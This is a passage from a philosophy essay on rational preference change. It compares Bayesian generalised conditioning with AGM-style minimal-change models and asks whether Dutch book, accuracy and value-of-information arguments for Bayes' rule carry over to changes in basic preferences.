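Under the rule, her new taste changes her preferences between restaurants, so she should now hope for the grill. But the rule doesn't determine whether she should have gone off fish in the first place. The calculation would be the same even if she had gone off fish because she read that it contained mercury, provided that her beliefs about mercury were not in the model. The formula uses only a new number for fish, so it can't be used to tell a changed basic preference from a changed derived one.

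### What the theorem proves

Generalised conditioning is correct only if the change leaves certain things alone. For every X and every member Aᵢ of the partition, the person's conditional desirabilities have to stay the same:

w(X | Aᵢ) = v(X | Aᵢ)

Bradley calls this the rigidity of conditional desire. Suppose the harbour also has a view worth 1 to the diner whatever she eats. The harbour is worth 2.6 at first, and −0.6 after fish loses 4 and meat gains 4 as before. Without the view it would be worth −1.6, so the view still adds 1. This seems right, because nothing that happened to her had any bearing on views.

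Bradley's main theorem assumes that a person's preferences satisfy the axioms of Jeffrey's theory before and after they change, and that her conditional preferences stay the same. These are her rankings on the supposition that a given Aᵢ is true. The theorem also assumes that desirability has no upper or lower limit, which ensures that her preferences fix her degrees of belief uniquely. Bradley proves that generalised conditioning on the partition can turn any probabilities and desirabilities that represent her old preferences into ones that represent her new preferences. So someone who stays consistent and keeps her conditional preferences fixed has, in effect, followed the formula.

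The theorem also implies that a person who keeps her conditional desires rigid must keep her conditional degrees of belief rigid. In the picnic example, news of sun is worth 2, which is 5 less than sun with a picnic and 1.25 more than sun without one. The value of sun is an average of those two values, weighted by how likely she thinks a picnic is given sun, so that probability must be 0.2. If she keeps both differences fixed, she must therefore keep her old confidence in a picnic given sun.

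None of this proves that people ought to keep their conditional preferences fixed. Bradley gives an argument that they should. A person who supposes A to be true has already taken A into account, so how strongly she actually believes A should make no difference to what she prefers on that supposition. He finds this persuasive about wants, but her conditional beliefs might still change and alter her conditional preferences. Ruling that out requires a separate argument for keeping conditional beliefs fixed, such as a Dutch book argument. He also gives a case in which conditional beliefs seem to change for good reason. If I learn that somebody is going to take the bus, I may infer that he knows it is reliable, and so become more confident that he will be on time if he takes it. Bradley is therefore inclined to treat his theorem as describing where generalised conditioning applies, and he regards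 such formulas as aids to judgement.

Rigidity can also fail because of how a person learns something. Bradley mentions people who learn about the effects of alcohol by drinking it, or learn that there is a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it. He excludes these cases because the experience had a "non-rational effect" on the person. The woman who loses all pleasure in sailing after a friend drowns is a harder case. Bradley's *Conditional desirability* (1999) stresses that conditional attitudes are part of what a person thinks now and do not predict what she would feel if the condition came true. Before the accident, she might have valued sailing as much as ever on the supposition that her friend had drowned. Classical conditioning would then have her go on enjoying it. Conditioning does not settle whether the effect of grief is also non-rational, because that is a question about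 warrant.

A theorist could still model the sailor by generalised conditioning, with her loss of interest in sailing as part of the input. Grüne-Yanoff cites a result of Bradley's that for any two states of mind of the kind Jeffrey's theory describes, generalised conditioning on some partition leads from one to the other. The rule therefore excludes nothing until someone specifies which partition the experience affected. If it affected only the diner's tastes for fish and meat, the rule doesn't allow her to lose her taste for views as well, but she could always say that the experience had affected that taste too.

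### The smallest change that restores consistency

Bradley's rule needs a new desirability for every member of the partition, and people often start with much less. A diner may know only that she now likes one dish better than another. Hansson designed his model for such changes. He adapted it from a theory of belief revision, known as AGM, that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. AGM describes how someone can accept a new statement without contradicting herself while giving up as few of her old statements as possible. Hansson replaced statements about the world with statements such as "A is better than B". His model uses no probabilities or desirabilities.

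Hansson distinguished four kinds of preference change. In a revision, a person acquires a preference, as when the diner from the opening section comes to prefer Chinese food to Afghan. In a contraction, she gives up a preference without acquiring the opposite one. In an addition, she fits a new alternative into her ranking, perhaps because another restaurant has opened. In a subtraction, an alternative drops out. A contraction may require her to give up more than one preference. If she prefers Afghan to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, it follows that she prefers Afghan to Chinese, so she can't give up that preference without also giving up one of the other two.

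Revision raises a similar difficulty, which Haret and Wallner, in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences* (2022), illustrate with a streaming service. The service has worked out that a user likes an arthouse film best, then a biopic, then a comedy. The user reports liking the comedy better than the arthouse film. Three films can stand in six orders, and three of these put the comedy above the arthouse film:

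| New order | What it keeps of the old order | Pairs it reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy, arthouse, biopic | Arthouse over biopic | 2 |
| Biopic, comedy, arthouse | Biopic over comedy | 2 |
| Comedy, biopic, arthouse | Nothing | 3 |

All three orders are consistent. As with the diner's three restaurants, choosing the order that reverses the fewest pairs rules out the last and leaves the other two tied.

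Hansson's model can break such ties with information about which comparisons should change first. If the user has just watched the comedy again, it would be natural to start with the comparisons that involve it. The service would then give up "biopic over comedy", keep "arthouse over biopic", and display the comedy first and the biopic last. But the old ranking does not contain this information, so the service has to get it from another source.

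### Grüne-Yanoff's objections to the Bayesian model

Grüne-Yanoff thinks Hansson's approach handles these cases better than Bradley's, which he criticises on four grounds. One is that the Bayesian model is unrealistic. He gives the example of his favourite lunch spot, which has 23 items on its menu. He realises that he has changed his mind about two of them and wonders what this means for the rest. To apply generalised conditioning, he would need a complete and consistent new set of desirabilities for all 23.

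By the time he had those, he would have answered his own question. The model can therefore be criticized for leaving out an important part of preference change, which is how one reversal spreads through a ranking. If the partition consists of the Afghan, Bangladeshi and Chinese restaurants, the formula for the new desirability of the Bangladeshi restaurant reduces to w(B) = w(B), so all three of the orders that would remove the diner's cycle satisfy it.

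Grüne-Yanoff also objects that the model leaves out relevant information. It has no measure of how similar a new ranking is to the old one, and it does not record which comparisons a person has made. Suppose two people both prefer A to B and B to C, but only one of them has also formed a preference for A over C. Both then come to prefer C to B, and later B to A. The person who never compared A with C can accept the new preference and keep C over B. The other person now has a cycle, and must give up either C over B or A over C. Desirabilities cannot capture this difference, because assigning numbers to A, B and C already ranks A against C. A Bayesian might reply that someone who prefers A to B and B to C is committed to preferring A to C, whether or not she has thought about it. The example works only if a rational person can lack that preference.

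Grüne-Yanoff's last criticism is that adding a measure of similarity to the Bayesian model could make its recommendations worse. He tries two measures on a person who ranks four alternatives in the order A, B, C, D and then comes to prefer C to A. The first measure counts how many alternatives get a new desirability. By this measure, moving A from first place to last is among the smallest changes because only A moves, yet it reverses three pairs. The second adds up how far the desirabilities move. By this measure, swapping A and C is among the smallest changes, yet it also reverses three pairs. Two other orders fit the new preference and reverse only two pairs. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that one should count reversed pairs, since each comparison a person has to give up adds to the burden of changing her mind.

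I doubt that the number of reversed pairs is always the right measure of how much someone's preferences have changed. Someone who gets food poisoning at her favourite of twenty-one restaurants, and moves it from the top of her list to the bottom, reverses twenty comparisons but has changed her mind about only one restaurant. It would be odd to call this a more drastic change than a reshuffle of the middle of the list that reversed fifteen.

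The criticism that Bradley's rule does not show how one reversal spreads is the strongest of the four. Bayes' rule also needs its input from elsewhere, but working out how a reversal spreads is part of what an assimilation rule is supposed to do. Bayesians have the means to add this step. Some of them already revise beliefs by choosing the new probabilities that are closest to the old ones on a suitable measure of distance. Preferences could be revised in a similar way, because desirabilities show how strong each preference is, which a list of comparisons does not. Suppose Afghan food was worth 10 to the diner, Bangladeshi 9 and Chinese 0, and she now comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. If she makes the sum of the squared changes as small as possible, Afghan and Chinese both move to about 5, with Chinese just ahead, and Bangladeshi stays at 9. She gives up her slight preference for Afghan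 over Bangladeshi and keeps her strong one for Bangladeshi over Chinese, which seems sensible. If the gaps between the three were equal, there would still be a tie, and other measures of distance would give other results.

Grüne-Yanoff grants that his comparison puts the Bayesian model at a disadvantage, because he considers only changes of taste that begin with a new preference between two options, and Bradley designed the model for richer inputs. Hansson's model does badly on a case that suits the Bayesian model. Before the diner's tastes swapped, she ranked fish first, then the harbour, then the grill, then meat. If she learns only to put meat above fish, she has to reverse at least three pairs, and every way of reversing exactly three leaves the harbour above the grill. With the smallest change, she would therefore still choose the harbour, which serves fish nine times out of ten, even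 though she now prefers meat. To avoid this, Hansson's model would need to represent how likely each restaurant is to serve fish. Grüne-Yanoff lists difficulty with such instrumental links among the model's weaknesses.

### Why change as little as possible?

Both approaches are conservative. Hansson's keeps as much of the old ranking as it can, and Bradley's keeps the old conditional desirabilities. Grüne-Yanoff formulates the conservative principle as the claim that a person is justified in keeping a preference that is consistent with her other preferences until something defeats it. A preference is defeated when she has reasons against it at least as good as her reasons for it and giving it up would be consistent with her other preferences.

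He offers three arguments for the principle. First, changing one's mind is hard, because it takes effort to work out what has to change and because some preferences are hard to get rid of. Someone may decide for the sake of consistency that she should no longer want cigarettes, but still want them. Second, preferences store the results of past thinking. A woman may have forgotten why she decided never to use a certain bank, and still be wise to avoid it. Third, people need fairly stable preferences to carry out long plans and to remain recognisably themselves.

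Saving effort is a weaker reason to make the smallest change than it seems, because that change may be hard to find. *Efficient minimal preference change* (Alechina, Liu and Logan 2015) gives a fast method for removing a single preference from a set while disturbing the rest as little as possible. Removing several at once in this way is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast in every large case. A person with many preferences might do better to make a larger change that she can work out quickly.

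The argument from past thinking applies only to preferences that came from thinking. If an advertisement or a hypnotist produced a preference, it reflects no reasoning worth preserving, but the principle still protects it until the person finds a reason against it. Long plans give someone grounds to stick with a career or a city, but they depend less on how she ranks Bangladeshi and Chinese food.

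A simpler argument for conservatism resembles the rationale for Bayes' rule. Going off fish gives the diner no reason to care less about views, just as learning that the restaurant was full gave Ruth no reason to change the relative probabilities of the remaining possibilities. This argument supports leaving a preference alone when the change has no bearing on it. It doesn't help the user of the streaming service, who has to give up one of two preferences and has no more reason to give up one than the other.

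Counting pairs also fails when the change does bear on other preferences. Grüne-Yanoff imagines that the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants are very similar and both have a Pakistani chef, while the Chinese one is quite different. A diner who comes to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one then has some reason to prefer it to the Bangladeshi one too. She should probably rank the Chinese restaurant first and the Bangladeshi second. This completely reverses her old ranking, and it is the one result that counting pairs rules out. Grüne-Yanoff admits that Hansson's model has no easy way to express a condition such as "if this preference changes, that one must change too". Bradley's model can do somewhat better if the diner's new attitude concerns a feature that the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants share, such as their style of cooking, because the formula would then pass the change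 on to both.

### Ranking one's own comparisons

Haret and Wallner later proved that the tie between the two film orders is hard to avoid. They considered methods that choose the rankings closest to the old one, using a measure of distance that meets four conditions. The distance between two rankings must be the same in both directions, must not depend on the names of the alternatives, must increase with the number of reversed pairs, and must ignore any parts the rankings share at the beginning and end. No such method can always express its result as a single preference statement, meaning a list of comparisons that all hold at once.

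In the film example, the two closest orders are comedy > arthouse > biopic and biopic > comedy > arthouse. They share only the comparison comedy > arthouse. But that comparison alone would also permit comedy > biopic > arthouse, which the method has just rejected. So the service has to store a set of alternative statements, which makes the method harder to apply again when the user next reports a preference.

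Haret and Wallner's solution is to rank a person's comparisons by how reluctantly she would give them up. Suppose her old order is A, B, C, D and she comes to prefer C to A. She starts with that new preference and adds every old comparison that cannot conflict with it, so A, B and C all stay above D. Then she goes through the comparisons between neighbours in her old order, from most to least firmly held, adding each unless it would create a cycle. If she holds A over B more firmly than B over C, she adds A over B and must leave out B over C, so her new order is C, A, B, D. If she holds B over C more firmly, her new order is B, C, A, D.

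They also proved a converse. If a method always produces a single complete ranking and satisfies four conditions, it must behave as if it were following some ranking of the old comparisons. The most important condition is that the method builds the new ranking only out of the new preference and comparisons from the old ranking. The others deal with contradictory input, differences of wording, and preferences that arrive one after another. So to get a unique answer, a person has to know which of her preferences matter more to her, and the conditions do not determine that.

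Work since then has not removed the need for this extra information. In *Conditioning Accept-Desirability models in the context of AGM-like belief change*, Coussement, De Cooman and De Vos (2025) combine conditioning and AGM in a general theory of decisions under uncertainty. They find that their conditioning rule satisfies all the AGM axioms in two important special cases, one of them ordinary propositional logic. But the rule describes how to respond to observing an event, so it covers preferences that change because beliefs change, not changes of taste.

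Ertemel (2026), in *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation*, studies preference changes that involve no new information. A person already knows how her options compare on two dimensions, and something prompts her to give one dimension more weight. In one example, a household can either replace a working car or keep it and give more to charity, and is asked to think harder about the long-term moral consequences. Ertemel assumes that an option can move ahead of another only if it is strictly better on the emphasised dimension. An existing preference therefore cannot be reversed if the preferred option is at least as good on that dimension. The possible new rankings are exactly those that keep all such preferences.

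Suppose the household at first ranks a new car above a holiday and a holiday above a donation, while the moral ranking is donation, car, holiday. Both rankings put the car above the holiday, so that preference is safe, but the donation can move up. It may stay last, overtake the holiday, or overtake both, which leaves three possible rankings. If further prompts strengthen the emphasis step by step, the household's choices can only move towards morally better options, and it never returns to one it has abandoned. Researchers can test this prediction. But Ertemel's conditions single out one new ranking only when every existing preference is safe, in which case the ranking does not change.

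## Do the arguments for Bayes' rule carry over to preferences?

Bayesians argue that someone who plans to revise her beliefs in any way other than by Bayes' rule does badly by a standard she already accepts. She exposes herself to a sure loss of money, expects to hold less accurate beliefs, or makes worse use of what she learns. If one of these arguments also worked for basic preferences, it could show that we are required to change them in a particular way, which the models of Bradley and Hansson do not show. The question concerns only basic preferences because Bayes' rule already covers derived ones.

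### A certain loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned in passing that anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability is vulnerable to a Dutch book. David Lewis extended the idea to changes of belief over time. Teller published the argument in *Conditionalization and observation* (1973) and credited it entirely to Lewis.

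The argument assumes that a person's degrees of belief fix the prices at which she will trade bets, so someone who is 60 per cent confident in H will pay 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if H is true. It also assumes that she has decided in advance how she will respond to anything she might learn, and that a policy is irrational if it lets somebody take her money whatever happens.

Suppose Nora thinks there is a 0.5 chance of rain before a race (E), and that if it rains, a certain horse has a 0.6 chance of winning (H). But she plans to be only 0.5 confident that the horse will win once it has rained. A bookmaker who knows this sells her a bet for 0.60 that returns 1 if the horse wins, with a refund if it stays dry. He also sells her a side bet for 0.05 that returns 0.10 if it rains. If it does rain, he offers to buy the first bet back for 0.50, which she then considers a fair price.

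| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the horse | −0.60 + 0.50 = −0.10 | 0 |
| Side bet on rain | −0.05 + 0.10 = +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Total | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If it rains, Nora no longer holds the bet, so it doesn't matter whether the horse wins. If she had planned to be more than 0.6 confident after rain, the bookmaker could also have guaranteed a win by taking the other side of the bets on the horse. She avoids a sure loss only if she plans to be exactly 0.6 confident, as conditionalization requires.

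The bookmaker needs to know the plan. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* explains that someone who follows no rule and merely finds herself 0.5 confident after the rain is not vulnerable in this way, since nobody could have known beforehand which bets to offer her. The lost money is mainly a symptom of a conflict between Nora's plan and the opinion she already has about the horse's chances if it rains.

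A similar trick works on someone whose preferences change. Suppose a man owns a ticket to the ballet. Today he would rather see a film, so he pays 1 to swap his ticket for a film ticket. Tomorrow he will prefer the ballet, so he will pay 1 to swap back. He will then have the ticket he started with and be 2 poorer. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump.

In *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, Pettigrew and Briggs (2018) defend conditionalization, but they use a change in what someone wants as an example of a harmless change of mind. Someone buys cinema tickets on Saturday morning, no longer wants them in the afternoon, and sells them to a friend for slightly less. He would have had more money if he had done neither, but Pettigrew and Briggs see nothing irrational in this, because each choice was the best one in his view when he made it.

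If being open to a money pump were irrational, growing up would be irrational too. A child of eight might happily trade a place at a good school for a trampoline, and at eighteen pay a great deal to reverse the trade. A dealer who knew how children change could make money from nearly all of them. Only people who never changed their basic preferences would be safe from every such dealer. The Dutch book argument picks out one way of changing beliefs from among many, but applied to basic preferences it would rule out any change, which is hard to accept as a requirement of reason.

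If the man with the ballet ticket knows that he will swap back tomorrow, he can see today that he will end up at the ballet whatever he does, so he keeps his money. (Decision theorists call someone who plans around his own later choices "sophisticated" and someone who ignores them "naive".) Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher suggested that people in Nora's position can likewise see the loss coming, so they should refuse the first bet.

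This doesn't always work. Suppose a woman has a cellar full of red and white wine. Today a bottle of red is worth 6 to her and a bottle of white 4, and she knows that tomorrow these values will be reversed. Today a dealer offers her a bottle of red for a bottle of white plus 1. Tomorrow, whatever she does today, he will offer her a bottle of white for a bottle of red plus 1. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with the wine she started with and is 2 poorer. If she refuses today's offer, she will still accept tomorrow's, and by today's values she will lose 3, because she will give up a bottle worth 6 plus 1 for a bottle worth 4. So by today's values she should accept today's offer, even though she knows she will lose 2.

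The bookmaker can trap Nora in the same way by announcing that, if it rains, he will pay 0.50 for a bet on the horse, whether or not she has dealt with him before. By her present beliefs, selling him that bet after rain would lose her 0.10 on average, and refusing today's bets wouldn't prevent the sale.

So foresight can fail to protect either woman, and it does not explain the difference between them. Nora now holds two conflicting views about how likely the horse is to win if it rains, and she can resolve the conflict by changing her plan. The wine drinker's values do not conflict in this way, because she values red more today and expects to value white more tomorrow. She predicts this change but does not plan it, and correctly predicting it is no more irrational than correctly predicting that a hypnotist will alter her beliefs.

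### Accuracy

Many philosophers would rather not base a rule for belief on gambling. Leitgeb and Pettigrew argue that if a change would make a person's beliefs more accurate, by her own best estimate, then as far as her beliefs are concerned she should make it, even if it would leave her open to a Dutch book. They and others therefore argue for conditionalization on grounds of accuracy.

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, imagine a person choosing a plan that assigns new degrees of belief to each thing she might learn. She should choose the plan that she now expects to leave her least inaccurate. The best-known measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, the squared distance between a degree of belief and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. If Nora plans to be confident to degree x in the horse after rain, the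 inaccuracy she expects in that event is

0.6 × (1 − x)² + 0.4 × x²

This comes to 0.24 if x is 0.6, and to 0.25 if x is 0.5 or 0.7. So Nora expects to be most accurate with 0.6, her conditional degree of belief. This result depends on the measure having a property that philosophers call strict propriety, which means that anyone whose degrees of belief obey the probability laws must expect them to be more accurate than any others. The Brier score has this property. If inaccuracy were instead measured by simple distance from the truth, which lacks it, Nora would expect to do best by being certain that the horse will win.

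Pettigrew and Briggs question why Nora's present beliefs should be the standard, particularly if she has no good evidence for them. They also note that some decision theorists reject the rule that one should maximize expected value, and allow people to give extra weight to bad outcomes. Their own argument needs neither assumption. They evaluate a person's starting beliefs and her plan as a pair, adding up the inaccuracy of her beliefs before and after she learns, and they compare pairs case by case.

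Nora starts by giving the horse a 0.60 chance if it rains and plans to drop to 0.50. Suppose instead she had started at about 0.533 and planned to stay there, with the chance of rain still at 0.5. The table shows the sum of her Brier scores at the two times for each of the three possibilities.

| | Rain, horse wins | Rain, horse loses | No rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 if it rains, then 0.50 | 1.280 | 1.480 | 0.380 |
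| 0.533 if it rains, then 0.533 | 1.278 | 1.478 | 0.376 |

The second pair is more accurate in every case, though by tiny margins, so Nora can see that her own pair is worse without judging how likely each case is. Pettigrew and Briggs aimed to prove that every pair that departs from conditionalization has a rival that is more accurate in every case, and that no pair that follows the rule has such a rival. Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found a counterexample to one part of their theorem and looked for ways to repair the argument. The standard arguments also assume that whatever a person becomes certain of is true. Pettigrew (2020) generalised the dominance argument to remove this assumption.

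These arguments support planning to conditionalize, but showing that Nora must carry out the plan once it has rained takes another step. Perhaps it is irrational to abandon a plan when nothing unexpected has happened. Or perhaps she should still judge by her earlier beliefs, although they are out of date because they leave out the rain. In *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023), Pettigrew returns to an idea that he and Leitgeb had proposed and that he had since given up. On this view, Nora should keep using her old probabilities to weigh the possibilities, but count only those her evidence leaves open.

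All these versions compare a degree of belief with the truth. Whether or not the horse wins, Nora's 0.6 is some distance from the result. If a diner values fish at 2 and meat at −2, there seems to be no result to compare these numbers with.

Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe's example is a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the list, the shopper should change the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the detective should change the record. Beliefs are like the record and desires are like the list. A belief is mistaken when it doesn't match the world, while a desire is only unsatisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* accordingly applies accuracy arguments to attitudes whose role is to represent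 the world.

One could still measure how far the world is from what a person wants. But Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that a person can close that gap either by changing the facts to fit her preferences or by changing her preferences to fit the facts. Zinke thinks that changing one's preferences can seem morally right in some cases. But a general rule of changing preferences to fit the facts would be absurd, because a prisoner could get a perfect score by coming to want to stay in prison.

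A realist about value would reply that desires do have something to match. On this view, some things are better than others whatever anyone wants, and a person who wants the worse thing more is making a mistake. The Desire-as-Belief thesis is one precise version of this view. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) formulates it as the claim that a rational person desires a proposition exactly as much as she believes or expects it to be good.

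If this is right, the accuracy argument carries over almost unchanged. Suppose a woman thinks a quiet life has a true value of either 2 or 8 and considers these equally likely. The strength of desire with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 5. If evidence then makes 8 three times as likely as 2, the best strength becomes 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 8 = 6.5. Her desires would follow her beliefs about value, and those beliefs would follow Bayes' rule, so she would need no separate rule for desires.

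David Lewis's argument against the thesis rests on the assumption that a proposition's desirability does not depend on its truth. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* shows that this assumption is inconsistent with the decision theory Lewis was using. Even without the assumption, however, the paper refutes every version of the thesis that allows only two levels of goodness.

Realism is also much more believable about some wants than others. Many people think that a taste for cruelty is mistaken, but few think there is a fact about whether fish is better than meat. A realist could say that a meal is good to the extent that the diner enjoys it. A diner's preference for fish could then match a fact, but it would be a derived preference, based on a wish for enjoyment and a belief about what she enjoys.

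### Judging a change by the wants one has now

Someone who does not believe in true values could still use an argument of the same form as the accuracy argument. In Greaves and Wallace's version, a person judges her future beliefs by her current beliefs, so perhaps she can also judge her future wants by her current wants.

The trouble is that her present wants nearly always favour themselves. If the diner's tastes for fish and meat swap, she will choose the grill, which by her present tastes is worth 3.2 less than the harbour restaurant. So by those tastes she should avoid the swap if she can. More generally, if a change in what she wants affects nothing except what she chooses, then

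U_old(what she would choose with new wants) ≤ U_old(what she would choose with old wants)

because the right-hand side is, by definition, the best she can get by her old wants. At most she can break even, and then only if her new wants happen to lead to equally good choices.

A person's current beliefs also come out best by their own standard, since strict propriety requires her to expect them to be more accurate than any others. But Nora's current beliefs give her a reason to replace them if it rains, because she can see today that 0.6 would then be a better degree of belief in the horse than her current one. The diner's tastes give her no such reason to change them, because nothing she could learn would make disliking fish a better way of getting fish.

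Exceptions occur when a change in wants has effects of its own. The woman who swims only for her health has a good reason to become like the one who enjoys being in the water, since she would swim more often and mind it less. A man might want to lose his craving for cigarettes, or to become fond of his partner's children because they would notice if he were pretending. In such cases, a person's present wants can give them a reason to change, but only because of the results. They would have just as much reason to use hypnosis if it worked as well, so such reasons don't help us decide which experiences justify a new basic preference.

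They also support every starting point equally. Once the diner's tastes have swapped, she will be as unwilling to swap them back as she was to swap them in the first place. A bully can correctly predict that if he became kind he would pass up many chances to bully people, and given what he wants now, this counts against becoming kind. If he were already kind, the same reasoning would count against becoming a bully. People's tendency to protect their goals may help to predict what they will do, but it is not evidence that those goals are worth protecting.

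### Free information and free changes of taste

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a person who maximizes expected utility should never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before she decides. Ruth's choice about the new restaurant shows why. With no further evidence she stays at home, which is worth 3 to her, because going out is worth only 2. She thinks there is a 0.4 probability that the restaurant is full, and she can find out before she decides. If it is full, going out is worth 6 and she goes. If it isn't, going out is worth about −0.67 and she stays at home. Before she looks, the evening is therefore worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.2, which is 1.2 more than if she decides without looking.

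The general result is

sum over E of P(E) × (highest EU given E) ≥ highest EU without learning

It holds because she could always ignore what she learns and do what she would have done anyway. She acts differently only if the evidence has made another act look better.

In 1976 Peter Brown turned this into an argument for conditionalization. He valued each updating plan by the choices it would lead to. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out the proof. For each piece of evidence, the conditionalizer picks the act that does best on average over the possibilities that the evidence leaves open. So no other plan can do better, by her present beliefs, when the results are added up over all the evidence she might get. Pettigrew and Briggs add that for any other plan, there is some set of options for which she should expect conditionalizing to do strictly better.

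Brown's proof uses one utility function throughout. Ruth evaluates the evening today with the same utilities she will use to choose after she has seen the restaurant. If her wants can change in between, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose friends offer to tell her for free whether the restaurant is full, but an hour with them will leave her unwilling to go out. She will then stay at home whatever they tell her, so by her present utilities the evening is worth 3 and their news is useless. If the hour instead leaves her unable to bear staying at home, she will go out even when the restaurant is empty. By her present utilities, the evening is then worth only 2, which is less than she could have had by not meeting them.

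Good showed that free information cannot make an agent's choices worse in expectation, judged by her present utilities. By the same standard, a free change of taste that brings no information cannot make them better. Many real experiences both inform people and change their tastes. For example, a year abroad teaches a student about the world and also changes what she wants from it, and no general theorem covers the combined effect.

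### Expecting to change one's mind

If Ruth is going to conditionalize, she can't expect the evidence to raise or lower her confidence on average. She is now 0.5 confident that the restaurant is good. With probability 0.4 she will find it full and become 0.75 confident, and with probability 0.6 she will find it not full and become 1/3 confident. The average is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.5, which is her current confidence. If she expected to end up at 0.6 on average, she should already be 0.6 confident.

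Bas van Fraassen made this into a principle called Reflection in 1984. On the supposition that she will later believe H to degree n, a person should believe H to degree n now:

P_now(H | P_later(H) = n) = n

It follows that her present degree of belief should equal the average of those she expects to have later. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, gives an example that makes this principle attractive. You have an envelope with your blood test results, and somebody tells you that when you read them you will be optimistic about your health. You should be optimistic now. But Hedden also gives counterexamples. A woman who knows that tonight she will be drunk and sure that she can drive home safely should not believe it now. Someone eating cereal should not become unsure what she is eating just because she will have forgotten it in ten years. Defenders therefore add that the principle applies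 only if the person expects to stay rational and to lose no evidence.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposed a version for desires, on which a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. If she knows that tomorrow she will wish she had taken the other job, she should want the other job today. Arntzenius argued that evidential decision theory, which values an act by how welcome the news of it would be, violates this principle, while causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would cause, does not.

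For derived wants the principle works much as it does for beliefs. Going out is worth 2 to Ruth now, and it will be worth 6 with probability 0.4 and about −0.67 with probability 0.6, which also averages 2. *Desire Reflection* sketches a proof that the principle for desires follows from the one for beliefs, provided that the person's desires change only as a rational response to new information. If so, it would be surprising for evidential decision theory to violate the principle for desires.

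The proviso excludes basic wants. *No Regrets* states in a footnote that the principle does not rule out foreseeable changes of taste. The principle would be hard to believe if it did. A teenager who is sure that she will love gardening at sixty need not love it at sixteen. If the principle covered tastes, the diner who knows that her tastes will swap would already have to prefer meat, and nobody could foresee a change in her own tastes unless it had already happened.

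Hedden thinks people should defer to their future beliefs, as they would to a weather forecaster's, when their later self will have more evidence or judge it better. The analogy with tastes fails because this deference depends on expertise. A sixty-year-old knows more about gardening than a teenager does, and the teenager can learn from her what it is like. But she can be an expert on what is worth wanting only if there are facts about what is worth wanting, and only a realist is entitled to assume there are.

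### Rationality at a single moment

Hedden rejects Reflection for a more radical reason, which also applies to conditionalization. In his view, what a person ought to think at one time never depends directly on what she thought at another, and she is no more bound by her own past or future attitudes than by anyone else's. Sarah Moss has defended similar ideas, and Pettigrew and Briggs take their point about the cinema tickets from her. Lenman reports in *Reasons without Humans* that Hedden also rejects the rule that a person's ultimate preferences must not change over time. If Hedden is right, neither beliefs nor preferences have a binding rule of change, so it is a mistake to ask why only beliefs have one.

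Hedden argues partly from puzzles about personal identity. In one, a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and builds a perfect copy in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. Conditionalization ties the beliefs of the woman in Los Angeles to those of the original only if they are the same person, so one would have to settle that question before working out what she should believe. But it seems enough to know what evidence she has.

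Hedden's other argument concerns memory. Guardians toss a coin to decide whether a traveller will reach a city by a mountain road or by one along the sea, and she is sent by the mountains. If she had come by the sea, they would have replaced her memories of the journey with false ones of the mountains. Once she arrives, she should be only 50 per cent confident that she came by the mountains, because she would have the same memories either way. But on the road she was certain, and she has since learned nothing that bears on the matter, so if she conditionalizes, she will stay certain. Ordinary forgetting raises the same problem.

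Hedden answers the Dutch book argument by comparing it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what they judge best and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Nobody concludes that either is irrational. Hedden sees Nora before the rain and Nora after it as two such people. The comparison fits the wine drinker very well. If two sisters shared her cellar, and one liked red and the other white, the dealer could take 2 from them in the same way, and it would be odd to say that either had the wrong taste in wine.

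Critics reply that believing and wanting are things people do over time. A person gathers evidence, draws inferences and reconsiders, and she can do these things well or badly even if her beliefs and desires at each moment look acceptable on their own. Pettigrew and Briggs reply instead that it is better to have accurate beliefs over a whole lifetime than inaccurate ones, and that this gives a person a reason to make her beliefs at different times fit together. They admit that a sceptic can insist that only accuracy at each moment matters, and they do not know how to settle the disagreement.

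Even if Hedden is right, beliefs and preferences still differ. His example is Fickle Frank, a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, and Hedden has to explain why without appealing to a rule about change. He answers that Frank's evidence is the same at lunch as at breakfast and supports the same beliefs, so at least one of Frank's opinions must go against it. This explanation works only if a given body of evidence permits just one set of beliefs, which many philosophers deny.

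The same answer would work for preferences only if just one set of preferences were rational in any given situation. Hedden's chapter *Replacing Diachronic Principles* (2015) discusses uniqueness claims of this kind, along with Hume's view of preference and the idea that desires are beliefs about the good. A realist could accept such a claim, but Hume's followers cannot, since they allow any basic preferences that are consistent with one another. If they also accept Hedden's view, they can still criticise Frank, but they cannot criticise a man who at breakfast wants to be a monk and at lunch wants to be a banker.

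## Can preference change be learning what one likes?

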